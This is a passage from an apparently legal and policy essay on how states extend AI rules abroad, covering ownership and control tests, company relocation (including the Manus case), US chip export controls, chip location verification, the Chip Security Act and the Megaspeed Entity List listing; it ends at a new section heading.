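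The United States still regulates some foreign subsidiaries through their parents. Since 2012 its Iran sanctions have covered foreign companies that an American person or company owns or controls. The test is met by holding at least half the shares or a majority of the board seats, or by otherwise controlling the company's actions, policies or personnel decisions. The penalties fall on the American parent, so the United States does not need to enforce anything abroad, but the subsidiary still faces a conflict if its host state forbids it to comply.

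### The ownership tests in use today

Unlike the orders in the Fruehauf and pipeline cases, most American ownership tests that matter to AI companies put the duty on suppliers, by limiting which foreign companies they may supply. An American company that refuses to sell chips to a foreign subsidiary is obeying the law of its own country, so nobody has to decide whether the subsidiary is an American national.

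The oldest of these rules is the 50 Percent Rule of the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers US sanctions. If people or companies whose property the United States has blocked own 50 percent or more of a company, its property is blocked too, even if the company is not on a sanctions list. The rule covers direct and indirect ownership, and since 2014 OFAC has added together the stakes of different blocked owners. It does not cover control without ownership, although OFAC can separately list a company because a blocked person or company controls it.

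Until September 2025, a company on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a licence for American goods, could buy them without one through an unlisted subsidiary. The Affiliates Rule, introduced that month, was meant to close this loophole, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends “Affiliates Rule” for One Year* (2025). It extended the restrictions to foreign companies that listed parties own at least 50 percent of, "directly or indirectly, individually or in the aggregate", in the words of Fenwick's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule*. It applied to owners on the Entity List, on a list of military end users and, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Was It a Bird?* (2025), on some of the Treasury's sanctions lists. It did not apply to companies in the United States. If several listed owners faced different restrictions, the strictest applied.

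The US suspended the Affiliates Rule for all countries from 10 November 2025, about six weeks after it took effect, as part of a trade deal with China. It was due to return a year later, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps it suspended through 10 January 2027. *Out of Control*, an article in the Chicago Journal of International Law, describes the bargain as a legal weakness, because a rule is harder to justify on security grounds if the government will give it up in exchange for economic concessions.

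American chip controls use a third test, which depends on where a company has its headquarters and needs no list of names. They require a licence to send advanced chips almost anywhere in the world if the recipient or its ultimate parent, the company at the top of the chain of ownership, is headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. This test has become important for foreign data centers. It is simple to apply when one company owns all the others in the chain, but more open to dispute when nobody holds a majority, because the term "ultimate parent" specifies no percentage of ownership.

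Private companies can set ownership tests in their contracts. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars companies from using its AI models if their "ownership structures subject them to control" from places where it does not offer its services, such as China. This includes companies "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly" by companies with headquarters in those places. Anthropic said that Chinese companies had been getting access through subsidiaries in other countries. These restrictions are terms of service, so they raise no question of jurisdiction. Anthropic can refuse customers but cannot fine them, and it can change the terms at any time.

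### The tests applied to a chain of owners

Suppose company T is registered in a country where Anthropic offers its services. L1 and L2 are Chinese companies whose property the US Treasury has blocked. L1 owns 60 percent of a holding company, H, which owns 40 percent of T. L2 owns 10 percent of T directly. Unconnected investors from countries that Anthropic serves own the rest of T and H.

Since L1 owns at least half of H, H is blocked as well, and the Treasury counts H's entire 40 percent stake in T. Adding L2's 10 percent brings the total to 50 percent, so T is blocked. The Treasury does not multiply the stakes along the chain, which would give L1 only 0.60 × 0.40 = 24 percent of T and bring the total with L2's stake to 34 percent.

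At exactly 50 percent, T falls just short of Anthropic's threshold of more than 50 percent, but the broader wording on control may still bar it. If L2 bought another 1 percent, T would probably cross the threshold, although Anthropic's announcement does not specify how to count indirect stakes or whether to add several owners together.

Other arrangements separate the two tests more clearly.

| Who owns or directs T | Treasury's 50 Percent Rule | Anthropic's terms |
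|---|---|---|
| L1 owns 49 percent | Not blocked | Barred only if the stake gives control |
| L1 owns 30 percent and L2 owns 20 percent | Blocked | Barred only if the stakes give control |
| L1 owns 49 percent of H, which owns all of T | Not blocked | Barred only if L1 has control |
| A Chinese company on no US list owns all of T | Not blocked | Barred |
| L1 owns no shares but runs T under a management contract | Not blocked | Unclear |

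In the third row, L1's economic interest in T is 49 percent, but the Treasury counts none of it because H is not blocked. In the last row, L1 may have more power over T than a majority shareholder would, yet the Treasury's rule does not apply. Anthropic's terms refer to control through "ownership structures", a phrase that may not cover a contract.

If L1 and L2 were on the Entity List instead, the Affiliates Rule, once back in force, would give the same results as the Treasury's rule. While the Affiliates Rule is suspended, ownership alone does not extend the Entity List's restrictions to T in any of these cases.

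### Fixed percentages or actual control

A fixed ownership percentage lets a supplier know in advance whether a sale is legal. This matters when a mistake can lead to prison or a large fine. Two officials looking at the same share register should also reach the same answer, which makes it harder to favour one company over another.

Even so, the share register may be hard to get. Many countries do not publish the names of companies' owners, and a stake may pass through several such countries. The Affiliates Rule left much of the work of tracing ownership to exporters. If they knew that a customer had a listed owner but could not determine the size of the stake, they had to resolve the question or apply for a licence. Egan, Fisch and colleagues (2025), in *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, advise companies to use the suspension to address "ownership visibility gaps".

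The more serious weakness is that owners can keep their stakes just below a known threshold. A listed owner with 51 percent can sell 2 percent to a friendly investor and lose little of its influence. In January 2019, when the Treasury removed sanctions from En+, the Russian energy and metals group of Oleg Deripaska, who was himself sanctioned, it required more than a smaller stake. Deripaska cut his holding from about 70 percent to under 45 percent, and the Treasury also insisted on limits to his voting rights and changes to the board. It could negotiate these terms because it was dealing with one well-known company, while an exporter with thousands of customers cannot do the same.

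A test of actual control deals with such arrangements more directly. Lowenfeld's report suggests that a 51 percent holding is enough by itself, and that 30 percent may be enough if the owner appoints most of the directors and nobody else has a comparable stake. Management contracts, debts and technology licences can also give control. Control depends mainly on whether the outsider directs or approves the company's principal decisions. A lender who can veto new loans does not control the borrower, because the veto covers only one kind of decision.

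A legal test based on control risks covering almost every company in a country where the government can interfere with any business. British sanctions law covers companies that a sanctioned person controls, even if that person owns no shares. In October 2023 the English Court of Appeal remarked that, on a broad reading, Vladimir Putin might control every company in Russia. A High Court judge soon adopted a narrower reading, under which Putin must already have influence over a company, and the ability to take it over if he wished is not enough. But for some weeks it was hard to tell which Russian companies the sanctions covered. A rule against Chinese control of AI companies would raise a similar problem because, as Anthropic points out in explaining its terms, Chinese law can compel companies to share data and cooperate with intelligence services wherever they operate. This is true regardless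 of who holds the shares.

The choice between an ownership threshold and a test of actual control should depend on who has to apply it. A chip seller can check a percentage but cannot see who makes a customer's decisions. A parent company knows which subsidiaries it directs, so a law that makes it responsible for them can fairly use actual control. A licensing authority could treat 50 percent ownership as conclusive and investigate smaller stakes itself, with the burden of proof on the authority. Investigating would be slower and more expensive, but training runs that cost hundreds of millions of dollars are few enough to make it practical.

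Under a registration test, Firm F's subsidiary belongs to State B and falls outside State A's law, but under a test of ownership or control, State A's law would cover it because F owns it and directs the run. State A would have a stronger legal basis for ordering F itself not to carry out or commission such a run anywhere, although State B could order the subsidiary to continue, as France did with Dresser-France. State D can similarly regulate the data center operator in State C because the operator is headquartered in D.

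## Whether companies relocate to escape AI rules

Rules on nationals and subsidiaries abroad matter most if companies move AI work to avoid regulation. Public debate often treats threats to leave as actual departures, and it tends to confuse moving some work, such as a training run, with moving the company, including its headquarters, senior staff and ownership. The home state can still regulate the managers and the parent company when only some work moves, but it may have much less power to regulate a company that has moved entirely.

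A company can also move its headquarters without moving most of its work. Tesla moved its headquarters from California to Texas in 2021, then announced a global engineering headquarters in Palo Alto, California, in 2023.

### What AI companies said and what they did

| Date | Rule at issue | Statement | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | The EU's AI Act, then a draft | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it would stop operating in the EU if it could not comply | Within days he said it had no plans to leave. It later opened EU offices and signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI |
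| July 2024 | EU rules, mainly on personal data | Meta said it would not release its next multimodal model in the EU | Meta withheld the model but kept its European headquarters in Dublin |
| August 2024 | SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of very large models | OpenAI said the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state | The governor vetoed the bill |
| September 2025 | California's review of OpenAI's corporate restructuring | The Wall Street Journal reported that executives had discussed leaving; OpenAI denied having plans to | The state allowed the restructuring, and OpenAI promised to stay |

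None of these companies relocated. Meta did what it had said it would, but that meant withholding a product from customers, not moving its work. The two California cases are weak evidence either way, because the companies never faced the outcome they had objected to. They do show why a company might talk about leaving, since California's attorney general listed OpenAI's promise to stay among the concessions he had won.

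California's later law, SB 53, is a somewhat better test. Since January 2026 it has required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept their headquarters in San Francisco. But the law's duties are light, so their staying is weak evidence of how they would respond to a strict limit.

Public statements are also a poor sample, because a company that quietly puts its next project elsewhere has no reason to announce it.

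### Four premises

The argument that strict rules drive AI development abroad needs four premises:

1. Complying with the rules is expensive.
2. Moving is cheap.
3. The new location has laxer rules.
4. The old home state can no longer regulate the company or its work.

Estimates of the cost of compliance vary widely. Yew and colleagues cite one of up to €400,000 for bringing a system into line with the AI Act, and another of up to 17 percent of development costs. Firm F's run uses 32,500 chips for ninety days, or 70.2 million chip-hours, which would cost about $140 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. Compliance would add up to about 0.3 percent to that by the first estimate, and up to 17 percent, or about $24 million, by the second. Few companies would move abroad to save €400,000, but some might to save $24 million.

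A company can easily move a training run on rented chips, but relocating the company itself is difficult because its researchers have families and because investors and rival employers cluster in a few cities. If AI rules do cause relocation, computation should therefore move well before headquarters do.

A company that relocates may not find much laxer rules. Texas, where several Californian companies have moved, has its own AI law, which took effect on the same day as SB 53. A developer that leaves the EU but keeps selling there is still subject to much of the AI Act.

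### Evidence from pollution rules

Economists have long studied a similar claim, that strict environmental rules push dirty industries into countries with lax ones, known as pollution havens. Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2017) reviewed this research in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* and concluded that strict rules can measurably affect trade, jobs and plant location in the short run, mostly in energy-intensive industries. These effects were small compared with those of transport costs, access to customers and the quality of local workers. In an earlier study of energy prices, they found that widening the price gap between two countries by 10 percent increased imports by only about 0.2 percent.

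The effect on individual companies can be larger. Hanna (2010), in *US Environmental Regulation and FDI*, used data on American multinationals from 1966 to 1999 to compare companies that the Clean Air Act affected more and less heavily. Regulation increased the affected companies' foreign assets by 5.3 percent and their foreign output by 9 percent. Companies looking mainly for lax rules would be expected to favour developing countries for this investment, but the heavily regulated companies did not.

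These averages may understate the risk for AI. Ederington, Levinson and Minier (2005), in *Footloose and Pollution-Free*, found that regulation affects trade more in industries that can move easily, and that the most polluting industries tend to be hard to move. AI training is easier to move than a steelworks because a developer who rents chips can switch to a cheaper contract in another country.

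*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines how the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, affected companies' computing. It uses records from a cloud provider to compare European companies with similar American ones. Two years after the law took effect, the European companies stored 26 percent less data and did 15 percent less processing than expected from this comparison. The study measured how much companies stored and processed, and a company can reduce both without relocating.

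The pollution studies mostly concern rules that make production somewhat more expensive, whereas a company that obeys a ban loses the whole project. The German army spent heavily to train in the Soviet Union because it could not lawfully do the same work at home. The research on pollution havens therefore gives good reason to doubt that reporting duties or modest licence fees will drive AI companies abroad, but little reason to doubt that a cap on the size of training runs would.

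### Manus: what moved

The case of Manus, a company that moved nearly everything it had, counts against the premise that a home state loses its power over a company that relocates. Manus makes an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out tasks such as market research with little supervision. Engineers at a Beijing company founded in April 2022 developed the early version, according to Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*. A Singapore company followed in about 2023, and the product came out in March 2025. That spring, the American investment firm Benchmark led a $75 million funding round. In mid-2025 the company moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore. On 29 December 2025 it announced that it was joining Meta, for a price the press put at between $2 billion and $2.5 billion.

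Sources disagree about what Manus left in China. Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) describes the original Chinese company as dissolved, but TechNode's *China bars foreign investment in Manus AI project* (2026) names two affiliates in Beijing that were still active in April 2026. The second account fits better with Meta's statement, quoted in Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground*, that it would wind down Manus's remaining operations in China.

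Manus does not seem to have moved mainly to escape Chinese rules on AI. If it was avoiding any law, the most likely candidates are the American rules that have restricted US investment in Chinese AI companies since January 2025. Morgan Lewis explains that these rules led investors to press companies with Chinese origins to restructure abroad.

### How China stopped the sale

On 8 January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would assess the acquisition of Manus under its rules on technology exports, data transfers and outbound investment. The government eventually used another law. On 27 April the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks, part of the National Development and Reform Commission, banned the acquisition of the Manus "project" in a single sentence and ordered the parties to undo the deal, which had closed four months earlier.

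The office gave no reasons, so lawyers have had to infer its legal basis. Chinese law allows security review of investments that foreigners make in China "directly or indirectly". Chambers infers that the office treated Meta's purchase of a Singapore company as an indirect investment in a project that had begun in China. On this reading, China relied on both the territorial link created by the development work in Beijing and the effect of handing control to an American company. The argument is plausible but has no clear limit, because almost any company founded by engineers who once worked in China could have such a link. These decisions cannot be appealed, so nobody could test the argument in court.

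Technology export controls would have been the more obvious tool, and Geopolitechs' *NDRC's Manus Decision and China's CFIUS* (2026) reports that many lawyers expected China to use them. But according to Morgan Lewis, China's list of controlled technologies had no entry for AI agents or large language models. O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) adds that export rules did not let regulators reverse a completed sale.

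China also had influence over the founders. In March the chief executive, Xiao Hong, and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, went to Beijing to meet regulators and then could not leave, according to a Reuters report relayed by Quartz (2026). The restriction's legal status is uncertain. Chambers notes that the Wall Street Journal described it as guidance rather than a formal exit ban, and that the commerce ministry said in April it was unaware of the matter.

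The order worked, and Manus announced in August that it was separating from Meta. RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that Beijing planned to let the founders travel again. It added that Chinese regulators still had to approve the separation plan. On 8 October the parent company said it was independent again and had raised more than $500 million. The investors included Tencent, and the company had reportedly considered a joint venture incorporated in China, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026). Manus, which had left China, may therefore end up partly Chinese again.

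China could not have seized the business in Singapore, so it relied on what the parties still had at stake in China. Morgan Lewis lists the founders' personal and family ties, the company's remaining connections and the buyer's commercial interests. Meta earned about $18 billion from customers in China in 2024. A buyer with no Chinese revenue and founders who stayed away might have ignored the order. A government that needs a court order to stop people from leaving the country would also have less influence than China had.

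State A would start from a stronger position with Firm F than China did with Manus, because F's headquarters and engineers are still in A.

### China's rules after Manus

China has since adopted broader regulations, in force since 1 July 2026, that provide for supervision of outbound investments throughout their life. In *China's new investment rules impact overseas expansion*, Lim and Loo (2026) report that one lawyer expected investments in sensitive sectors to slow in the short term, while an entrepreneur who regularly works with Chinese AI founders said the founders were largely unfazed. Exit rules that took effect on 15 September let the authorities stop citizens from leaving the country in cases involving risks to technological security, according to IANS's *China’s new ‘digital iron curtain’* (2026).

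On 16 October two ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the export control list, which had been too narrow to cover Manus. According to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), the draft would restrict exports of a large model's core technology if the model meets any one of three conditions: at least 10^26 operations, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place among the world's ten most capable. Technology already released as open source is exempt. Comments were due by 15 November, but exporters have had to register transfers since the day the draft came out.

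China's draft export controls focus much more on who gets the technology than on where the computers are. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that Chinese companies running their own computing centers abroad could qualify for easier treatment, such as automatic licences. Selling access to a model over the internet would not count as exporting the technology. A Chinese company could therefore train and serve a model abroad with relatively little difficulty, but would need permission to sell the underlying technology to a foreign buyer.

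### Other reasons to build abroad

Many AI data centers are abroad for reasons that have little to do with avoiding AI rules. The Abu Dhabi campus, for example, is planned to draw 5 gigawatts, more than 200 times as much as the chips in Firm F's run. OpenAI and its partners planned to use 1 gigawatt of that. Few places in the United States can supply that much power at one site without a years-long wait for grid connections and new power plants. Abu Dhabi also had a state-backed builder, and it is closer than the United States to customers in South Asia and East Africa.

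The Gulf projects subject their developers to an additional American control, because the advanced chips need US export licences. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips each for G42, the Emirati company building the campus, and Humain, a Saudi state-owned company. An American developer trying to escape regulation would be unlikely to choose a site that needed an export licence when it could do the same work at home without one.

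Companies sometimes build data centers in another country because of rules that have nothing to do with AI. In 2019, Singapore largely stopped approving new data centers, whether or not they were for AI, because of their demand for land and power. It began accepting applications again in 2022. In the meantime, construction boomed across the strait in Johor, Malaysia.

The best evidence that a developer moved to avoid a rule is that it could not lawfully have done the same work at home. A move soon after a new rule is also more suspicious than one planned years before it. Motives can still be mixed, and they can change after a data center abroad is finished. For example, if the United States later capped the size of training runs, developers would already have chips in Abu Dhabi and could move a run there with a contract and a few days of data transfer.

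## Law that follows the chips

The chips in an Abu Dhabi data center are subject to American export law even though most of them have never been in the United States. The law applies to the chips themselves, regardless of who owns the data center or the nationality of its engineers.

Most governments control exports at the border. The US export regulations, the EAR, also cover what happens to an item afterwards. A shipment from one foreign country to another counts as a re-export, and a change of user or use inside a foreign country counts as an in-country transfer. Either may need a licence from BIS. An item that is "subject to the EAR" needs a licence only in some cases, depending on what it is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

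### Three ways an item comes under US export law

Items of US origin stay subject to the EAR wherever they are, even if they pass through another country first. The American toolmaker Applied Materials sent chipmaking machines to its Korean subsidiary for assembly and then on to a Chinese company on the Entity List, and the stop in Korea made no legal difference. In February 2026 the company agreed to pay about $252 million, twice the value of the goods and the most the statute allows, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026).

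Under the *de minimis* rule, foreign-made goods are also subject to the EAR if they contain more than a minimum share of controlled American parts or software. The threshold is usually 25 percent of the item's value, or 10 percent if it is going to one of a few countries such as Iran or North Korea. Only content that would itself need a licence for that destination counts. If a German machine sells for $200,000 and contains $30,000 of such content, or 15 percent, the EAR would cover a sale to Iran but not a sale to a country with the 25 percent threshold. Some sensitive items have no minimum, and BIS also set none for its new control on data centers that serve Chinese-headquartered customers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a covered American chip stays under that control even after someone builds it into a foreign server.

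These two rules would miss most AI chips, because a chip made in Taiwan is not of US origin and may have no American parts. The foreign direct product rule covers them. It applies to foreign goods made directly from certain American technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment came from such technology. The version for AI chips, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule*, applies only to items that meet both a product test and a destination test.

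An Nvidia H100 easily meets the product test. Engineers in California design it with American software, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures it with machines from several countries, including essential American ones. Its computing power is also well above the controls' threshold. The destination test now covers the whole world, and BIS kept it that way in November 2026. American law therefore applies if a Taiwanese company sells a server full of H100s to a Brazilian one, even though neither company is American and the server never enters the United States.

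The rule dates from 1959, but few people outside the field had heard of it until 2020, when the United States extended it to goods made for the Chinese company Huawei. Between 2020 and 2024 the German company Bosch sold Huawei and its affiliates about $72.4 million of foreign-made sensors and car software without a licence. In June 2026 Bosch agreed to a penalty of $36.2 million, half the value of the sales. The company had reported itself and settled, so no court considered whether the United States had jurisdiction over the sales.

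A chip manufacturer does not always know who its customer is buying for. In 2024, analysts found a TSMC chip inside a Huawei AI processor, four years after TSMC stopped supplying Huawei. The US Bureau of Industry and Security now makes manufacturers presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data center chip unless they can show otherwise. In November 2026, it allowed fewer ways to show this for designers in certain countries.

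### A concentrated supply, and Chinese chips

A developer who dislikes one country's rules can choose among dozens of other countries with data centers, but only a few companies can supply its chips. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, and only ASML of the Netherlands sells the machines that print their finest features. Two Korean companies and one American company make almost all the fast memory. All of these companies depend on American technology, so the United States can threaten to cut off any that ignores its rules. If the governments of the few places where these companies are based agreed to, they could limit large training runs nearly everywhere, even without the consent of the states that host the data centers.

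This works only as long as developers need those chips. Huawei's Ascend 910C, which it began shipping in volume in 2025, had on paper about four fifths of an H100's speed. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. That was a small number next to Nvidia's output, but it equals about 160,000 H100s, enough for almost five simultaneous runs the size of Firm F's if the chips worked as efficiently in practice. A limit on single training runs would fail much sooner than an effort to stay ahead of China in total computing power, because a developer would need only a few tens of thousands of chips from a supplier outside the agreement to get around it.

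Events in 2026 suggest that Chinese chips still did not meet Chinese demand. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing in December that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. Smugglers would have few customers if buyers could get enough equally good chips at home. Nvidia had also stopped selling its H200 chip in China, even though BIS had agreed in January to consider licences for it case by case. That is harder to interpret, because Chinese buyers may have found alternatives or one of the two governments may have obstructed sales.

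The United States claims some authority over Chinese chips too. In May 2025 BIS warned that using them, including specific Ascend models, risks violating US export controls, with penalties that can include prison (summarised by Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg). BIS argues that Chinese companies probably designed or made the chips with American software or tools. A European cloud company with American customers will take this warning seriously, but a Chinese company without any has little reason to. The legal claim would fail for chips made entirely with Chinese tools.

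### From a ban on China to a worldwide rule

The first controls on AI chips, in October 2022, depended mainly on destination. They required a licence to export to China any chip that exceeded limits on both computing power and the speed of its connections to other chips. Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800 for China, with the same computing power as its controlled chips but slower connections.

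BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the test of connection speed and relying mainly on total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the numbers. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 990 × 16 = 15,840, more than three times the main threshold of 4,800. The H800 has the same TPP, so the rule covered it too. BIS also extended the licence requirement to about forty more countries and added the headquarters test, which covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad.

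The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 went much further. It would have required licences worldwide, under what Kharon calls a three-tier framework. Close allies would have got chips almost freely, most other countries would have faced limits on quantity, and countries under an arms embargo would have been largely shut out. The rule also covered the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the most advanced closed models. Industry and several allied governments objected, and on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

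But the rule remained in the regulations. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to decide whether the press release announcing the change was itself a rule, and Pillsbury says companies had to judge the risk for themselves. The AI Diffusion Rule had also moved the older requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies to a different section of the regulations (Holland & Knight, 2026), and exporters asked whether BIS had stopped enforcing that requirement too. BIS did not publish guidance until 31 May 2026, when it said the requirement still applied wherever the subsidiary was (Crowell & Moring, 2026). By then, Quartz (2026) reported, there were questions about whether Chinese companies had already obtained advanced Nvidia chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia.

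BIS formally removed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights, on 19 November 2026. As a result, American law now covers chips in a foreign data center but has no comparable control on models trained there.

### Five countries with a new licence requirement

The same November 2026 rule requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) cites a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips sold to these countries may end up with someone who could not have bought them directly. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries.

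Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, don't need this licence if the seller reports the shipment, but the other requirements still apply.

| Who receives the chips, and where | Is a licence needed? |
|---|---|
| A Chinese company in China | Yes, since October 2022 |
| A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia | Yes, since November 2023 |
| A Malaysian company in Malaysia | Yes, since November 2026 |
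| An American company's data center in Malaysia | Generally no, if the seller reports the shipment |
| A French company in France | Generally no |

The last two results can change if the data center will serve Chinese-headquartered customers on a large scale.

The exception gives American cloud companies a clear advantage over Malaysian competitors. It also makes legal sense, because if chips go missing, the United States can regulate an American parent company on grounds of nationality, while its only basis for jurisdiction over a purely Malaysian company is the chips themselves.

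A country's status under these controls can change quickly for diplomatic reasons. In July 2026 BIS agreed to let the United Arab Emirates' government and certain companies receive AI chips without a licence, citing the country's military partnership with the United States and its commitment to prevent diversion. By contrast, states that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and tighter controls under the November rule. Singapore said it was reviewing the rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026).

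### How anyone knows where a chip is

A licence condition is of little use if nobody can tell whether the buyer kept it. The traditional way to find out is an end-use check, in which an official visits the site and counts the goods. American officials need the host government's consent for this, and the servers can be shipped elsewhere within days of a check.

Reporting covers more chips but relies on companies for the information. Sellers know who bought chips from them, but not always who has the chips after later resales. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require foreign "neoclouds", smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits.

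The chip could also help to verify its own location. A trusted server at a known place sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so

maximum distance ≈ 100 km × round-trip time in milliseconds.

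If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip within 3 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 km away. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem nearer.

The method has limits. Busy networks and roundabout cable routes add delay, so a chip in the right place may fail the check. The timing is too coarse to distinguish Singapore from Johor, just across the strait. Anyone who extracted the secret key could use a small device in Singapore to respond in place of a chip in China. An owner can also disconnect a chip, which is suspicious but does not reveal where the chip is. Even an accurate location does not identify a person using the chip from another country.

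### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some form of checking. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would allow periodic site audits, certificates from American companies that keep control of the chips, timed signals of the kind just described, or other methods that the Secretary of Commerce approves. In March 2026 a House committee approved a revised version 42 to 0, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025).

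That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Nvidia's plans for its tracking software make his account more believable, although software that a cooperative customer installs is easier to build than a check that works against a smuggler.

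*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a non-lawyer, makes two sensible criticisms of the Act's March version. That version calls for "periodic" inspections, which an owner may be able to predict and prepare for, whereas nuclear inspectors rely on short notice. It also gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the first requirement. Because the department would choose the method, it could require only audits and no location signals.

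By 4 December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, the last committee chairman whose approval it needed, agreed to add it and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that this was the first time he had signalled support for them.

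### The Megaspeed listing

Megaspeed, a cloud computing company based in Singapore, reportedly bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. A joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) says that investigators opened an inquiry in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 they asked Nvidia for its sales records. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents inspected the company with Singapore's police. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation, which was still under way in November 2026.

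On 23 November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. Supplying them with any item subject to the EAR, not only chips, now requires a licence, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. The listing rule cites a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diverting chips. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the rule does not say any diversion took place. Megaspeed says its business is lawful, according to AiSeek's *US blacklists Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies* (2026). The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that Singapore's police found no offence, though investigations continue.

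BIS needed only a reasonable belief in a risk, not proof of a crime. It also needed no Singaporean court, because it was restricting what others could supply. But the listing came seventeen months after the inspection. Nvidia had decided to stop selling much earlier, and that may have mattered more. The listing also does not recover any chips, although it makes them harder to repair, update or legally resell.

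Naming companies one at a time is slow. CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) reports that BIS added names about every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024, but made no additions between October 2025 and late June 2026. With the Affiliates Rule suspended, BIS also has to list each subsidiary separately. Two of the Malaysian companies have the same three addresses, and a third has an address in the unit next door to one of those addresses, according to *米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに* (2026) from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. Someone who wanted to keep buying could register a new company under another name, and suppliers would have to spot the connection themselves.

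### Whether a state may attach its law to goods

International law gives people, companies, ships and aircraft a nationality, but not computer chips. In 1982, during the Siberian pipeline dispute, the European Communities argued that goods and technology have no nationality and that their origin does not give a state jurisdiction over whoever holds them abroad. If it did, every country that supplied a part for a machine could regulate everyone who later used the machine.

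The objection is weakest for goods exported from the United States, since a state that can ban an export can reasonably attach conditions to it. It is stronger for foreign goods with some American content, and strongest for the foreign direct product rule, which covers chips that were never on American territory. The United States can still invoke the protective principle or the effects doctrine, but both are contested in such cases.

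Defenders of the American rules reply that buyers accept the conditions. Nobody has to use American design software or buy an Nvidia chip, and the contracts usually require buyers to comply with US export law. This argument is strong for TSMC or a cloud company that signed such a contract, but weaker for someone who bought second-hand servers without signing anything and is still subject to the EAR. A company's consent also does not bind its government, which may disagree about whose law applies in its territory.

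The United States rarely has to win this argument, because it can punish a company by refusing to supply it, and no rule of international law obliges a state to sell its technology to everyone. Most companies that depend on American chips or customers comply without litigating, so the legal question has stayed open.

The chips in Firm F's run connect it to the United States, whichever country State A is. If the United States joined the agreement, it could require a licence to supply or use its chips for runs above 10^26 FLOP. An unlicensed run by F in State C would then break American law even if B, C and D had no rule against it. Current American licence rules depend on destination, headquarters and certain end uses, not on the size of a run, so they would stop F only if F or State C fell into one of those categories. They would not apply to chips made without American technology.

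## Rented computing in third countries

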